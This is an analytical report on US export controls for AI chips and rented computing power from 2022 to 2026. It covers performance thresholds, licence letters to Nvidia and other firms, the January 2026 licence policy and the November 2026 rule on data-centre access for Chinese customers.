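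Governments reply that in some states outsiders cannot tell civil and military users apart. China's leaders have made integrating civilian and military industry a national policy, and the authorities can press a company to share what it buys. Electronics sold to a shipyard for a ferry could be in a frigate a month later, and American officials can visit the yard only when Chinese officials arrange it. China now uses a similar argument against Japan, with a watch list of companies whose end uses it says it cannot verify.

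The reply is convincing for goods that are easy to move and hard to trace. It is less convincing as a claim about whole economies, because the governments' own procedures for removing companies from their lists only make sense if civil and military users can be told apart. A company on the American list can apply for removal by showing that it is not a military end user, and one on the Chinese watch list can apply after cooperating with verification.

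Ownership is even weaker evidence of what a buyer will do. A listed parent that controls a subsidiary can probably obtain its goods, so the 50 per cent rule makes evasion through new companies harder. But the rule also covers a firm in which two listed shareholders hold 30 and 25 per cent, though they may have no common plan, and it misses a firm in which a listed company holds 49 per cent and may in practice be in charge. The rule is easier to apply than a purpose test mainly because it depends on ownership, which can be checked in a company register, rather than on the buyer's future conduct.

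The American rule of November 2026 on data centres goes further in this direction. Its licence requirement depends on where the customer has its headquarters or, according to Morrison Foerster, where its ultimate parent has them. A Chinese-owned retailer renting enough computing power to forecast its sales is subject to the same test as a missile designer. Such a rule may be justified if the United States wants to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies in general. But the difficulty of identifying military users can justify applying it to the retailer only if there is a real risk that the retailer would pass the computing power on.

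## AI chips: thresholds and licence letters, 2022 to 2026

A seller of AI chips knows even less about a buyer's plans than a seller of ship electronics does, because the same processor can forecast shop sales or simulate a warhead. In October 2022 BIS used performance thresholds to add the most powerful of these chips to the US control list, and it introduced an end-use rule for supercomputers and chip factories. Its stated reason, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), was that AI models trained on such chips could improve the design and use of WMD, advanced weapons and surveillance systems. Over the next three years Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, repeatedly built products that fell just outside the list. Officials used "is informed" letters to stop some sales that the list allowed. These letters had begun in the 1990s largely as a service to exporters unsure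 about a customer.

### Total processing performance and performance density

The control list entry for AI chips now relies on two measures, which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines. Total processing performance (TPP) measures computing speed:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical number of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and neural networks consist mostly of this step. The industry counts it as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. An exporter can therefore usually multiply the speed on the data sheet by the bit length. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion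 on 8-bit numbers. If a chip handles several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result. Manufacturers often advertise higher speeds for calculations that skip zeros, but the formula excludes these speeds.

The other measure relates speed to the size of the silicon:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Only logic dies with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area.

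The entry's upper tier covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The lower tier covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92.

BIS added the density test in 2023 to stop designers from dividing a controlled chip into smaller ones. Suppose a designer cuts a die with a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres into two halves. Each half has a TPP of 2,496, well below 4,800, but its density is still about 6.0, so it remains in the upper tier.

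Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. This adds a kind of purpose test to the list, based on the seller's purpose rather than the buyer's. Nvidia soon sold a slower version of its best gaming card in China, with a TPP just under 4,800.

### The A100, A800 and H20

Nvidia's A100 was the standard chip for training large AI models when BIS wrote the 2022 rule. It performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 4,992.

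The 2022 rule set the same limit of 4,800, though it did not yet use the name TPP. A chip was covered if it reached this limit and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results, so a slow connection holds up the whole group. The A100 met both conditions. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing speed but a link of 400 gigabytes a second, making it somewhat less efficient in large clusters.

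BIS dropped the link condition in October 2023. Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that condition, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. BIS explained that chips below the old limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as quoted by Export Compliance Daily. The A800 now needed a licence because of its TPP alone.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which uses the same 814-square-millimetre die as the far more powerful H100 but with most of the computing capacity disabled. Its TPP is about 2,368, which is 32 points below the lower tier's first limit. The disabled circuits still count towards the area, so its density is only about 2.9, also below the 3.2 at which the alternative test starts.

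| | A100 | A800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 312 trillion | 312 trillion | 148 trillion |
| TPP | 4,992 | 4,992 | about 2,368 |
| Performance density | about 6.0 | about 6.0 | about 2.9 |
| Link to other chips | 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| October 2022 thresholds | Controlled | Outside: link too slow | Outside: computing speed too low |
| October 2023 thresholds | Controlled | Controlled | Outside: TPP and density too low |

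The H20 was weak at arithmetic but had very fast memory, and neither measure covers memory speed. A language model has to read its parameters from memory to produce each word of an answer. Reading 70 gigabytes of parameters once takes at least 21 milliseconds on an H100, which reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, and about 17.5 milliseconds on an H20, which reads 4,000. The H20 could therefore serve a single user slightly faster than the H100, although it had only about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP.

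Officials knew that memory mattered, and in December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that make such speeds possible (BIS 2024). But the new entry excluded memory packaged with a processor if the package mainly does processing. A Chinese company needed a licence to buy the memory alone but, at that point, generally didn't need one to buy an H20 with the memory attached.

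### Supercomputers and chip factories

Section 744.23 of the EAR, the end-use rule that BIS introduced with the 2022 thresholds, covered some of these sales. It applies to many chips and computers below the AI chip thresholds if the exporter knows they are for a supercomputer in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5). BIS extended it from China and Macau to the rest of the group in 2023.

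The rule controls chips by their use, but it defines that use by a technical parameter. It counts a system as a supercomputer if it has a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second, and 41,600 cubic feet is roughly the volume of a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high. An H20 performs about 44 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so about 4,500 of them reach the limit. An operator that installs 4,000, or spreads a larger number thinly enough through a bigger building, may stay outside the definition. The definition also fits scientific computing better than AI, because AI developers mostly use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers and a designer can cut a chip's 64-bit speed with little effect on their work.

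Fidelity's report on the H20 restrictions, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, quotes a group that argued buyers had already broken the rule. The group believed that a Tencent facility with H20s very likely exceeded the limit, and that the machine the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model probably did too. The DeepSeek claim is hard to establish from published figures. DeepSeek said it used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with a slower link. At 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second each, they add up to about 137 petaflops. The machine would exceed the limit only if it was larger than DeepSeek described, or if 32-bit operations were defined more broadly.

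Even a clear breach by the buyer would not prove that the seller had broken the law. Nvidia sells many chips through server makers and distributors, who may not know how many end up in one data hall.

The chipmaking part of section 744.23 is closer to a true catch-all. If an exporter knows that a factory in Macau or a D:5 country makes advanced chips, it needs a licence to supply anything subject to the EAR for chip production there, including unlisted pumps or cleaning fluid. Technical parameters again define the controlled use, since "advanced" logic chips are broadly those at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below. Unusually, the rule also covers an exporter that knows it is supplying a chip factory but does not know whether the factory makes advanced chips. That exporter needs a licence for listed chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology.

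### The letters of 2022 to 2025

On 26 August 2022, six weeks before the first thresholds, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, for any further export of the A100 or the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia, according to a company statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, reported restrictions at the same time (Fortune, 2022). The law firm Lowenstein (2022) traced the Nvidia requirement to the "is informed" paragraph of the military end-use rule and noted that BIS rarely used "is informed" letters.

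Nvidia warned that it could lose $400 million of sales in the quarter, while AMD expected no material effect. The letter could also have interrupted Nvidia's development of the H100, part of which took place in China, but within days officials authorised the exports the company needed to finish it. By November Nvidia was reporting that substitute products had largely made up for the lost Chinese sales.

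In November 2024 the Commerce Department wrote to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, after analysts found a TSMC-made die in an AI processor from Huawei. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, and the order had apparently come through another Chinese firm. The letter restricted TSMC's supply of certain AI chips, at 7 nanometres or below, to Chinese customers. The United States could restrict these sales from Taiwan because the EAR cover many foreign-made chips produced with American technology.

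The public rule came about ten weeks later, in January 2025. Until then, chip factories had often relied on the customer's account of what a chip could do. BIS called the new provisions "objective, bright-line rules" and said that commenters had asked for more guidance on due diligence. A factory must now presume that an advanced logic chip falls in the upper tier of the list and is meant for data centres. It can overcome the presumption with a data sheet from a designer that BIS has approved or authorised. Alternatively, the factory or an approved packaging company can confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors; the A100 has about 54 billion. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

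BIS responded to a deception about the customer partly by adding another parameter, which the factory can estimate from the die's size. It also kept a user test, under which designers with a Chinese parent company could not count as authorised. In November 2026 it left designers in the affected countries fewer ways around the presumption, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

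The H20 letter reached Nvidia on 9 April 2025. According to the company's disclosure, reproduced by TipRanks, the letter covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April it told Nvidia that the licence requirement would last indefinitely. Fortune (2025) reported that the restrictions also applied to AMD's comparable MI308 chip.

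Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments, but the final figure was $4.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025). AMD estimated its charges at up to $800 million. In July 2025 the administration reversed its position and said it would grant licences.

Chip designers also depend on specialised software, most of it from Synopsys, Cadence and the German-owned Siemens EDA. In late May 2025 BIS told the three companies that sales to China needed a licence because of the risk of military use, and Synopsys suspended its financial forecasts. BIS withdrew the requirement in early July, as part of a trade deal in which China eased its controls on rare earths.

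| Letter | Stated risk or trigger | What followed | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD, August 2022 | Military use in China or Russia | Public thresholds after six weeks | Nvidia: up to $400 million of sales at risk; AMD: nothing material |
| TSMC, November 2024 | TSMC-made die in a Huawei processor | Public rule after about ten weeks | No figure published |
| Nvidia and AMD, April 2025 | Use in a Chinese supercomputer | Reversal after about three months | Nvidia: $4.5 billion; AMD: up to $800 million |
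| Design software firms, May 2025 | Military use in China | Withdrawal after about six weeks | Synopsys suspended its forecasts |

### Letters as temporary control lists

A licence letter takes effect at once, while a public rule gives buyers warning. When some companies asked BIS for longer delays before its rules took effect, BIS replied that six extra months in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers. The 2023 thresholds came out with a 30-day delay, but a few days later officials told Nvidia that the thresholds already applied to its main data-centre chips.

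The obvious drawback of these letters is that the government does not publish them, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out. Outsiders learned of the Nvidia and AMD letters because publicly traded companies must tell investors about large losses. A privately owned chip designer has no such duty, so the total number of letters is unknown. Just Security describes the use of these letters for chips and chipmaking equipment as fairly regular, a clear change from Lowenstein's account of 2022.

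A letter also binds only the company that receives it. That would be a serious gap for pumps or valves, which hundreds of firms make, but it matters less for AI chips and design software, because officials can cover most of the American supply by writing to two or three companies. Foreign competitors not covered by the EAR can still sell.

In its letters to Nvidia, BIS used a power designed for suspicious transactions to write a temporary control list for one company at a time. The government justified the letters by a risk of military or supercomputer use, but they applied to every customer in China, whether a video service or a missile laboratory. Their scope depended largely on destination and technical specifications rather than purpose. The 2022 letter even covered future Nvidia chips that roughly matched the A100's processing speed and chip-to-chip link, much like the thresholds that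 followed in October.

That makes the letters weak evidence that end-use controls can replace thresholds. They mainly let officials quickly add a threshold they had missed. The two reversals of 2025 also had little to do with end use, since nothing suggests that Chinese buyers' plans for the H20 became more peaceful between April and July. Because officials can impose this kind of licence requirement without publishing a rule, they can also easily trade it away.

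### The licence policy of January 2026

On 15 January 2026 BIS changed how it reviews applications to sell advanced chips to China and Macau. The chips stayed on the control list, but BIS replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some of them. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second (Federal Register, 2026). The bandwidth limit brought memory speed, the feature that had made the H20 attractive, into the public rules nine months after the H20 letter.

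BIS named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than six times that of the H20. The MI325X is less than one per cent below the TPP limit, so officials seem to have set the limit to fit existing products.

An applicant has to meet a long set of conditions:

- **Supply.** Exports must not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. Total exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to users in the United States, measured by TPP.
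- **Use and user.** The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or WMD uses, and that no Entity List company is involved.
- **Customer checks.** The buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens its own customers. The applicant must also name certain intended remote users, since a buyer can rent out computing power.
- **Testing.** An independent American laboratory must check a sample from every shipment against the specifications in the application.

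The supply cap also discourages chipmakers from making special versions for China. A chip like the A800 or H20, with no sales in the United States, would have an allowance of zero, because the cap is half of a chip's US sales. BIS had spent three years adding new parameters to cover such chips, and a sales ratio is much harder to engineer around.

The laboratory checks only the chips. BIS relies on the applicant for information about the buyer's plans, and the applicant gets that information largely from the buyer. Under the rule, BIS will "routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant parts of the certification, by any method it thinks appropriate.

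The new policy applied only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. An application to send the same H200 to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial. This is odd if the aim was to keep computing power away from the Chinese military, since American officials could probably inspect a site in Malaysia more easily than one in China. BIS amended section 744.23 so that applications meeting the new criteria would receive case-by-case review under that rule too.

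Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, then pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. This is not evidence that staff skipped any of the conditions, but faster approvals could leave them less time to check a buyer's customers.

China's government restricted H200 deliveries more tightly than American licensing did. According to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026), the number of licensed buyers was growing in July 2026, but deliveries remained negligible. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, under import licences that China granted case by case. Each company's American allowance was up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China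 under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers by November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. Around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China, pending Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. With so few chips in use, there has been little chance to see whether buyers keep their promises about military use.

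## Computing power sold as a service: end-use rules of 2025 and 2026

A Chinese company can use an H200 without importing it by renting the chip from a data centre in Malaysia or Virginia, sending its data over the internet and downloading the finished AI model. Rules about shipments to China do not apply because the chip stays in a permitted country. BIS responded in May 2025 with a policy statement that applied the existing catch-all controls to some of this trade. In November 2026 it added an end-use rule that depends mainly on where the customer has its headquarters.

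### Why cloud access was not an export

BIS had created much of this gap itself through advisory opinions, which are official replies to questions about how the EAR apply to particular facts. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes three of them. In 2009 BIS advised that a provider of computing capacity is not the exporter when a customer creates data on its machines and sends that data abroad. In 2011 it concluded that the provider does not need an export licence for foreign IT staff who can see controlled data that customers keep on its network. In 2014 it advised that a company does not export a program by letting customers run it in the cloud, provided they do not download it.

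These opinions suited the services of the time. Without the 2014 opinion, a firm selling online accounting software might have had to treat every foreign subscriber as a possible export. The main danger in renting out a computer was probably that the customer would download something sensitive, such as a missile design, and BIS already had rules on exporting technology.

With AI, the customer lacks the computing power itself. By 2024 a Chinese company needed a US licence to own H100s in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company could generally buy the same chips without one and rent them all to the Chinese company.

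### The policy statement of May 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), dated 13 May, set out when BIS thought the catch-alls in Part 744 of the EAR, including the military-intelligence rule, could apply to AI training. It did not change the text of any rule.

The statement lists three activities that may need a licence:

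- exporting advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train AI models for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country such as China;
- changing the use of chips that a provider already has, so that they train models for such a company;
- supporting such training as a US person, through a contract, a service or employment.

The change-of-use provision relies on the EAR's term "transfer (in-country)", which means a new use or user within the same foreign country, even if the chip does not move. A Thai provider that bought chips to analyse hospital scans may therefore need a licence to use them for a Chinese client. The provision on US persons can also cover data centres inside the United States. An American cloud company does not export a chip that it keeps in Virginia, but training a foreign customer's model on it is a service by a US person.

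In each case the company must have "knowledge", which in US law includes awareness that something is highly probable. Under the statement, the company must know both that the training is for a party headquartered in one of these countries and that someone will use the model for WMD or military intelligence.

### Headquarters as evidence of a weapons use

Read literally, the headquarters condition narrows the statement. A provider needs no licence to train a model for a Chinese supermarket chain with no sign of a military connection, but it does need one if the client is the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department.

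Other passages come closer to treating where a party is headquartered as evidence of a weapons use. BIS says it has "determined" that access to advanced chips for AI training could enable WMD and military-intelligence uses in D:5 countries. In its closing advice to exporters, BIS says that AI training for parties headquartered in those countries may trigger a licence requirement, but does not mention weapons.

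A Chinese headquarters alone is weak evidence that a customer works for military intelligence. Suppose that one in every hundred Chinese companies renting chips for training does such work (an invented figure). A provider that knows only the customer's nationality then has a 1 per cent chance of supplying a military-intelligence project, which is not a high probability. For the probability to be high, the provider would need to know something more, such as that a defence research institute owns part of the customer or that the training data are satellite images of naval bases.

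But a foreign provider also had to consider the Entity List. BIS warned that it might list foreign parties that train models which "could support" WMD or military-intelligence uses for customers headquartered in these countries, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". A Malaysian company that depends on Nvidia chips could lose its business if it were listed. The safe course for such a company was to judge customers solely by whether they were headquartered in China, although under the catch-all rules a Chinese headquarters was at most a reason to ask questions.

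### Red flags and the 10-megawatt marker

On the same day, BIS published guidance for sellers of AI chips, with new red flags and suggested checks. One red flag is a data centre that does not or cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and floor space for the chips it has ordered, which suggests the chips may be going elsewhere. The guidance uses 10 megawatts as a marker for large installations. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so with cooling included, a 10-megawatt site can run roughly 7,000 H100s.

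A seller can check a site's grid connection much more easily than the purpose of an AI model, but the connection only helps to show whether the chips will be at the site. A genuine 10-megawatt data centre in Johor would pass this check whether its customers were Malaysian banks or a Chinese weapons laboratory.

### The rule of November 2026

Section 744.24 of the EAR took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. According to Morrison Foerster, an amount is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 "aggregate" TPP, the control list's measure of chip speed.

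The rule now applies based on where the customer is headquartered and the amount of computing power, and the exporter no longer has to know of a weapons or military-intelligence use. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the rule by the risk that such computing power could support WMD, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation, but none of these is part of the test.

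The rule uses "SI" ("Super Intelligence") throughout, where earlier rules used "AI". The change follows Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, and does not limit the rule to AI systems more capable than people.

The rule covers only items on the control list, so it is an end-use rule but not strictly a catch-all. Unlisted chips such as the H20 would not count towards the 12,000,000 TPP. The rule applies to both tiers of AI chips, servers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not to high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

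The rule also covers changes of use after a sale, because a manufacturer can know only what a data centre plans at the time, and a new site may not have signed up its customers yet. If a data centre in Indonesia first serves local firms and two years later offers a Chinese company more than the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original export. The rule also covers "indirect" access, such as a Chinese company renting through a reseller in Dubai. It removes the EAR's usual exemption for foreign-made products with little American content, so a provider can't avoid the rule by buying servers that a foreign manufacturer has built around American chips.

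Data centres that were already providing this much computing power when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". They must hold the licence by that date, so even an operator that applies promptly depends on how fast BIS decides. BIS reviews these applications case by case, whereas the January 2026 policy, as the previous section described, left a presumption of denial for H200 exports to a Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia. Unless BIS has since changed that policy, it treats a Chinese company that rents computing power in Malaysia more leniently than one that owns a data centre there.

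The rule and the 2025 statement cover different cases. In the following examples, the chips are H100s in a data centre outside the United States, and the provider knows who its customer is.

| Customer and job | May 2025 statement | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese translation company trains a model on 500 chips | No licence unless the provider knows of a WMD or military-intelligence use | No licence |
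| The same company trains on 2,000 chips | As above | Licence required |
| The same company runs a finished model on 2,000 chips | Does not cover running a model | Licence required |
| Chinese military-intelligence body trains on 100 chips | Licence required | No licence under this rule |
| Chinese online shop recommends products using 5,000 chips | Covers training only; no licence unless the provider knows of a WMD or military-intelligence use | Exempt |

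BIS did not repeal the older catch-alls, so the military-intelligence body's provider still needs a licence under them.

### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,824. If "aggregate" means the sum over all the chips, as seems natural, the threshold works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

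A provider could therefore rent out up to 758 H100s without a licence. These would take up a small part of a modern data centre and draw roughly 1 megawatt with cooling, a tenth of the marker in the 2025 guidance. Nvidia's later GB200 generation has a TPP of about 40,000 per chip, so the threshold equals 300 chips, or slightly more than four standard racks.

Training compute depends on speed and time. At full speed, 758 H100s perform about 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so assume they achieve 40 per cent of that, or 3 × 10^17. A training run of 10^26 FLOP then takes

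10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 10.6 years

and one of 10^25 FLOP takes about a year. The larger figure is the reporting threshold in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The smaller is the point above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

These times depend on bit length, which is a factor in TPP but not in FLOP thresholds. A developer that trains using numbers with fewer bits therefore gets more FLOP from the same TPP.

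| Bit length | Operations per second at the threshold, at 40 per cent use | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 3 × 10^17 | about 1 year | about 10.6 years |
| 8-bit | 6 × 10^17 | about 6 months | about 5.3 years |
| 4-bit | 1.2 × 10^18 | about 3 months | about 2.6 years |

The H100 has no 4-bit mode, but later Nvidia chips do. Training accurately with such short numbers is hard, so the bottom row shows something closer to a limit than to normal practice.

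So the threshold prevents a Chinese company from training one of the largest models without a licence on chips rented from a single provider, but not from training a strong one. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, which has the same TPP as the H100. At the same efficiency, 758 chips would finish that job in about five months.

BIS has used higher limits elsewhere. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) describes one in the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system, which BIS never enforced. An exemption in that rule would have let each buyer receive chips with up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, on the grounds that this amount posed no significant national security risk. BIS did not intend the exemption for Chinese companies, so a lower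 limit for them is consistent with the rule.

### How the rule adds up computing power

The threshold applies only to the computing power that a data centre provides to the customers in question, so a site with 50,000 chips can rent 700 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence under this rule.

It is less clear whether operators should count each customer separately. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to significant computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 100 H100s from the same site, each firm is far below the threshold, but their combined total exceeds it by about a third. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the chips that serve D:5 and Macau customers from the rest, which would make either count easier.

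The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centres", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Otherwise, a provider could split a large order between two neighbouring buildings to stay under the threshold. But the definition appears to depend on how the provider runs its sites, not on what the customer does with them. If a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers, it has 2,100 chips and none of the providers exceeds the threshold. Training one model across all three would be slower and harder because the sites would have to exchange results over long distances, but the company could fairly easily train three separate models or run a finished one.

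TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how many chips a company rents at a time, not how long it keeps them. This is convenient for the provider, which can check a contract against a fixed number on the day it signs.

### The recommender exemption

The new rule's only test of purpose is an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show. BIS considers that these systems do not pose the same threat. The Chinese retailer in the earlier discussion of military rules would therefore need a licence to forecast its sales on 800 rented H100s, but not to use them to recommend products.

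Like all purpose tests, this is difficult to apply because the provider has to learn what the customer is doing. The same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. ByteDance, for example, needs large recommendation systems for its video apps and also develops language models. A provider could write the permitted use into the contract and watch for signs of other uses, such as unusually heavy data traffic between chips. But recommendation systems and language models now often use similar neural networks, and a provider that reads its customers' code to tell them apart will lose customers.

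BIS seems to have accepted this risk to avoid disrupting ordinary internet businesses. A provider that relies on the exemption will probably need some evidence that the use is permitted, whereas under a catch-all the government has to prove that a company knew of a forbidden use.

### Identity checks on cloud customers

A headquarters test works only if providers know who their customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do, and to report those that train large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The department had not finished the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it.

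In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, introduced the Cloud Security Act. Under the bill, cloud providers could voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS' *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). That could help providers that already suspect misuse, but it would do little about those that choose not to look for it.

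The November rule adds a requirement that data centres and chip exporters carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers and find out whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls them, even through other companies. This is probably manageable for customers near the threshold. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, 758 H100s cost about $13 million a year, and a provider can reasonably be expected to know who is paying a bill of that size. It is harder when a customer has a newly registered Singapore parent and undisclosed investors. On paper its headquarters is in Singapore, and the provider needs a licence only if it knows that the ultimate parent is elsewhere.

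BIS has partly guarded against this by requiring exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The requirement applies whatever the exporter knows, so officials can examine a new data centre before it receives its chips. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

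### The case for the rule

The main argument for the rule is consistency. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as bringing the rules on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. If the United States has good reasons to keep a thousand H100s from a Chinese company, those reasons mostly still apply when the chips are in Johor and the company uses them remotely, because the finished model is the same and the company can download it. Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule an important step in closing loopholes that China had exploited for years, in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

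The rule also gives providers a clearer test than the 2025 statement did. A compliance officer can look up a customer's parent company and add up the chips in its contract, but can rarely find out whether a model will end up with an intelligence service. Providers face much less of the uncertainty that exporters complained about under the early catch-alls, because BIS has dropped most of the purpose test.

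### Objections

A provider that rents out computing power can cut off a customer within minutes if the customer turns out to work for a missile programme, whereas the United States cannot take back an exported chip. The provider can also record how much computing power the customer used and when. A government that forces Chinese customers off these services loses that leverage, and some of those customers will use smuggled or Chinese chips instead. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, similarly argued that blocking Nvidia's chip sales to China would surrender the market to Chinese rivals, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*.

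The value of this leverage depends on whether anyone uses it. Under the old rules no one had to inspect the logs or report a suspicious customer, so the United States gained little from being able to do so in theory. Licences could change this, since case-by-case review allows BIS to approve a rental on condition that the provider keeps records and cuts the customer off when told to.

The headquarters test also covers harmless work, such as weather forecasting and drug discovery. BIS can license such projects, but its officials would have to judge their purpose from the same limited evidence that made the purpose test difficult for providers.

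Lawyers have raised a separate concern about past business. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. BIS presents the new control as a "logical extension" of a licence requirement that already applied to chips "for" entities headquartered in D:5 countries. If "for" includes a customer that only rents the chips, some exporters may have needed licences they never requested. That reading would be hard to reconcile with the opinions of 2009 and 2014, on which cloud companies had relied for years.

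Foreign providers can object that the rule favours their American competitors. A Malaysian cloud company now needs a licence for the chips it installs in Kuala Lumpur, while an American company can install the same chips there without one if it files a monthly report. Both need a licence to provide computing power above the threshold to a Chinese customer. The difference makes sense if the United States finds its own companies easier to supervise, but it gives them a commercial advantage in five growing markets.

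The rule's authorship also drew criticism. BIS said it had issued the rule "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. Stan quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS licensing officers will have to apply definitions that other departments wrote, and details such as how to count linked sites matter a great deal in practice.

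Companies can submit comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster highlights the threshold and the method of adding up computing power as subjects to comment on. But BIS is unlikely to revise the rule before existing providers have to comply, because an interim final rule takes effect before the agency considers comments, and these providers will need licences just four weeks after the comment period closes.

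### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule controls the supply and use of chips abroad, not remote access as such. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another law firm's guide, concludes that the rule materially narrows the position in the advisory opinions but does not entirely overturn it. The rule requires a licence for exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. None of these applies to a chip that has never left Virginia, so the rule does not seem to stop an American provider from renting 10,000 H100s there to a Chinese company. The May 2025 statement covers that provider only if the provider knows of a WMD or military-intelligence use.

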